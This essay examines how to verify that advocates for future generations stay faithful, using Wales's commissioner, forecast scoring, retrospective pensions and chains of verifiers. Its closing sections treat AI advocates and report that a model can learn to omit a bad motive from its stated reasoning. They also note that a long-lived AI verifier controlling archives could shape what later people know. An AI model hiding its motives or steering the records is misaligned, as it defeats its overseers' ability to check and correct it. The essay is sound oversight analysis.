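Wales still has a commissioner for future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to set long-term objectives, and created the commissioner to advise them. Under section 20, the commissioner can review a public body, which must give evidence and respond to the recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. Commissioners used this power only twice in ten years, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee.

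In the best-known intervention, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport without using section 20. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the motorway in 2019 even though a planning inspector had recommended building it. He cited both the environment and the cost, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition.

Money limits the office too. An economist told the committee that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000. Ministers fund it, and new accounting rules prevent the commissioner from saving up for an expensive review. The committee wants parliament to appoint and fund the commissioner instead. It also wants the next government to consider letting him take public bodies to court, but it was wary of going much further. Two academics had told it that Israel's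 office ceased to exist because it had too much power.

Nobody checks the commissioner's own results very closely. The Auditor General for Wales examines public bodies, but told the committee that in practice the law lets him examine only how they set their objectives. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act had influenced planning and daily decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had not reviewed their objectives recently, and two of four new regional committees missed the deadline for publishing any.

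Most witnesses thought the commissioner was good value for money. The auditor had not tried to measure this and thought it would be difficult, if not impossible. Some of the praise came from councils the office advises, which may prefer a commissioner who helps them to one who embarrasses them, though one council leader said the commissioner should challenge public bodies more.

The commissioner also reports on progress himself, and his *Future Generations Report 2025* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025) draws on the government's annual well-being reports, conversations with hundreds of people from public bodies, and close collaboration with the auditor. The Senedd committee then drew on both his report and the auditor's. All three found mixed progress, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent inquiries would be. The present commissioner,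 Derek Walker, told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet its seven national goals. He was being candid, but he was also asking for changes to strengthen his role, and poor progress supports the case for them.

### Busy offices and better futures

Complaints received, reviews completed, objectives published and readers' approval are evidence of activity rather than of benefit to future generations. John and MacAskill support research offices inside governments partly because 91% of US congressional staff in a 1990 survey found one such office's reports useful. They also cite an estimate that the office's synthetic fuel studies helped save about $60 billion, which is closer to evidence of a benefit to future taxpayers.

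Audit Wales does report some outcomes. The number of homeless people in temporary housing arranged by councils roughly tripled between August 2020 and January 2025, from 3,577 to 11,203, and the number of children in care rose by 28% between 2015 and 2024. These figures don't show that the Act failed, because the pandemic and higher living costs would have hurt Wales under any law. To judge the Act's effect, a researcher would need to know how Wales would have done without it.

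More importantly, the figures are about people alive now. The Senedd committee thanked the children in its focus groups for representing the frustrations of future generations. A 15-year-old will live with today's decisions for perhaps 70 years, so she is probably a better proxy than a minister. But she might reasonably want money spent on her school when someone born in 2150 would prefer it spent on sea walls.

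### A leak in 150 years

Suppose a government has to choose between two designs for storing radioactive waste, and the cheaper one will probably leak after about 150 years. The commissioner for future generations approves the cheaper design, either because he didn't read the geologists' report, which would be neglect, or because he wants his next job from the ministers who are trying to save money, which would be betrayal.

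By the time the waste leaks, the commissioner, the ministers who appointed him and everyone who reviewed his work will be dead, so nobody who could have punished him will have seen the result. Nobody alive today knows what the people near the leak will want. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues list the difficulty of determining future people's precise interests among the main reasons governments neglect the long term. The woman with dementia also can't say what she wants, but a nurse can visit her and measure how far she walks.

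Waiting a few decades barely helps, because the evidence that would settle the matter comes too late to be useful for controlling the commissioner. Suppose the cheap design has a 0.5% chance of leaking in its first 30 years and the safe one 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of 30 years without a leak is then 0.995 / 0.999, or about 0.996, which lowers a 5% suspicion of the commissioner to 4.98%.

### Checking the procedure

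A verifier could ignore results and check whether the commissioner followed a good procedure, including whether he read the geologists' report, considered the safer design and explained his choice. Wales judges its public bodies in roughly this way. The method is also fair to the commissioner, because it doesn't blame him for an earthquake nobody could have predicted.

John and MacAskill would add posterity impact statements describing a bill's effects beyond the usual two to four years. A bill introduced in the House of Lords would have required public bodies to assess effects on people at least 25 years ahead or explain why they didn't need to. John and MacAskill also suggest that legislators could pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

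A disloyal advocate can also follow the procedure. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned the Senedd committee about "future-generations washing", in which bodies use the language of the Act while working against it. The insurance premium would be harder to fake because an insurer that charged too little could lose money, but few insurers expect to still exist in 150 years, when they would have to pay the claim.

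### Indicators and forecasts

A government can also track signs of whether the future is getting better or worse, such as carbon emissions or the number of threatened species. Wales has a set of national indicators, though public bodies don't have to use them to monitor their own progress. Ministers plan to review the set once every parliamentary term, according to the Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* (2025). Walker wants reviews to be infrequent, because changing the indicators makes progress impossible to assess.

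Organisations can game these indicators, as nursing homes did with their ratings, but indicators can mislead even when nobody games them. If a council stops maintaining a sea wall that should last 80 years, its finances improve at once and nothing visible happens to the town. An indicator of the wall's condition would help, but only if somebody thought to include it.

A commissioner could instead publish forecasts with dates and probabilities, so that others can score them as they fall due. One common score is

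(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If he gives a 90% chance that the seals on the waste store will pass inspection in ten years, he scores 0.01 if they pass and 0.81 if they fail.

Checking a commissioner's forecasts would eventually reveal whether he constantly exaggerates or doesn't understand his subject. But by the usual statistical standards, it takes about 120 forecasts to tell someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is right 70% of the time. Good forecasts about the next ten years may also be weak evidence of his judgement about the next 150. And nobody can check his forecasts about the safer design if the government doesn't build it.

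A more basic objection is that a commissioner can forecast accurately without being loyal to future generations. He could correctly predict that the cheap store will pass its first five inspections and still have approved it to please his ministers. He could also leave out the forecast that matters most, so someone else should choose some of the questions he answers.

### Pensions set by a later generation

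John and MacAskill's boldest proposal is a second house of parliament devoted to future generations, with members mostly drawn by lot. Decades later, officials would set each member's pension according to the long-term effects of the house's decisions. Officials could judge those effects using agreed measures, or the house sitting at that time could judge them. Members would have to be fairly young, so that they live long enough to receive the pension.

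John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* describes a version for an advisory assembly. For example, the assembly of 2056 would set the bonuses of the assembly of 2026. On its own, this encourages people in 2026 to care about 2056 but not about 2116. So the assembly of 2086 would judge the assembly of 2056 partly on whether it rewarded its predecessor properly, and so on. Each assembly then has a reason to consider what the next one will think and, indirectly, what later ones will think.

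If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, no later body will reward it for judging fairly. The scheme then works only if the assembly before it trusts it to be fair anyway, and every earlier assembly expects that trust to hold. If nobody knows when the scheme will end, honest judging can continue indefinitely, but so can corruption, where each assembly rewards the previous one whatever it did and expects the same favour. John thinks honesty is more likely because it is the scheme's official purpose and because voters would abolish a plainly corrupt assembly. That is plausible for bribery, but voters may not notice or mind an assembly that quietly favours the living.

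The scheme also works only if members expect it to last. An office with a 3% chance of abolition each year has a 40% chance of surviving 30 years. If the annual risk is 10%, the chance of surviving that long is 4%. Israel's commission operated for about five years. John therefore recommends mostly advisory powers and wants a separate body to pay the bonuses even if a government abolishes the assembly.

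The assemblies also need to all look the same number of years ahead. In John's example, assemblies plan 30 years ahead until 2059 and 60 years ahead from 2060, so nobody is responsible for people living from about 2090 to 2120.

Later judges must choose whether to assess an earlier assembly by what it could have known or by how things turned out, and John thinks neither is clearly better. Judging by results rewards luck, but it also gives members a reason to look for information that others have missed. Judging by what they could have known is fairer, but an assembly could protect itself by not commissioning research that might produce unwelcome findings. John expects the scheme to extend planning by a hundred to a thousand years at most, and nobody has tried it.

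### Ten verifiers in a row

Any scheme of this kind depends on a succession of people who each stay faithful to a purpose they didn't choose. Ten verifiers, spaced 30 years apart, would cover three centuries. If each independently has a 95% chance of staying faithful, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each has a 90% chance, it falls to about 35%.

Adding a second independent verifier at each step helps enormously, provided that either one can keep the chain going alone:

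| Chance that each verifier keeps faith | Ten steps, one verifier at each | Ten steps, two verifiers at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 66% |

The real gain would be smaller, because verifiers working in the same decade face the same politics. A government that abolishes one office for future generations may well abolish the other. In John's scheme, successive assemblies also depend on each other, since an assembly that expects the next one to cheat has less reason to be honest.

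A chain can also recover from a corrupt judgement if the original evidence survives. An honest assembly in 2116 could correct one made in 2086 by going back to the records of 2056. John wants independent archivists, with no political role, to record every decision and deliberation and prepare the material for later assemblies. They would also track slow trends that might be too small for any one generation to notice.

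### An AI advocate for future people

An AI agent could do much of the work in these proposals. It could write a posterity impact statement for every bill, including the hundreds that a small office never reads, or advise an assembly chosen by lot. A public body would presumably appoint the agent, so the government whose bills it criticises might also control the agent's instructions and budget.

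Scored forecasts suit an AI advocate better than a human one, because an AI could make thousands of them in a day. Testing an AI on history is harder, because a model that has read about a dam's failure in 1976 needs no foresight to advise against building it.

Delayed rewards work much less well for an AI model, which doesn't collect a pension. A government could withhold part of the provider's fee for 30 years, but at a discount rate of 8%, £1 million paid then is worth only about £99,000 today. OpenAI is about eleven years old, and its current managers can't be confident that it will exist in 2056, let alone that they will still work there.

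An AI advocate does have one great advantage, which is that a later judge could question it again. Nobody can ask a dead commissioner whether he would have approved the waste store if he hadn't wanted another job. A judge in 2176 could replay the old model's decision without an instruction to keep costs down, just as a verifier could replay the cancelled physiotherapy without the referral fee. That requires archivists to keep much more than its reports:

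| What to keep | What a later judge could do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, memory, tools and settings, and the software needed to run them | Repeat the decision with one fact changed |
| Instructions from the provider and the government, and their contracts | See whose interests the agent had orders to serve |
| Logs, and every document the agent received | Judge its advice by what it could have known |
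| The reasons it gave at the time, and the options it rejected | Check whether its behaviour in repeated runs fits those reasons |

A judge needs the model's weights, instructions and documents as well as its written reasons. OpenAI's researchers found that a model can learn to leave a bad motive out of its reasoning, so the written reasons aren't enough alone. Without the instructions and documents, the judge would be questioning the model about a decision it has no record of.

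Archivists would also have to protect the files from tampering. On the day of the decision, they could publish a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. Keeping copies in several countries would help protect against fire and hostile governments. But the weights of a capable model might help criminals, and the provider will regard them as a trade secret, so the copies would need guarding for as long as they remained dangerous. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is a useful start, but it doesn't cover decisions whose results arrive after the company has gone.

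### When the model changes every year

A Welsh commissioner serves for seven years, but an agent might run on seven different models in that time. One model's good record is weak evidence about the next, which may have learned different goals. If a ten-year forecast proves badly wrong, the provider will have long since replaced the model that made it and can say that the current one is better.

Replacing models also lengthens the chain. Suppose each new model takes over its predecessor's commitments, judges its work, and remains loyal with probability 0.99. The chain then has a 74% chance of remaining unbroken after 30 annual replacements, but only a 5% chance after 300, compared with 60% for the ten human verifiers. The provider could reduce the number of links by keeping one model in service for decades, but the model's knowledge would become increasingly outdated.

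An alternative is an AI verifier that lasts for centuries. It could remember what the commissioner promised in 2026, wait for the leak and judge him without relying on anyone's successors. If it had a 95% chance of staying loyal for the whole period, it would be much more reliable than the chain of ten.

But somebody has to establish that 95%, and today's auditors won't live to see whether the system is loyal in 2176. They could test it before it started, but their tests would have all the weaknesses of present audits. After that, each generation would have to check that it still served people not yet born rather than its operator, the government or itself, so it would still depend on the chain of human verifiers. The system would also need repairs and new knowledge, and whoever supplied them could change its goals. If the system controlled the archives, it might determine most of what people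 in 2176 knew about 2026.

Such a system would be safer as a witness than as a judge. It could remind each new assembly what earlier ones had promised and point out forecasts that had fallen due. People would still decide on the rewards, and independent archives would hold copies of the records so that anyone could catch errors in the system's account.
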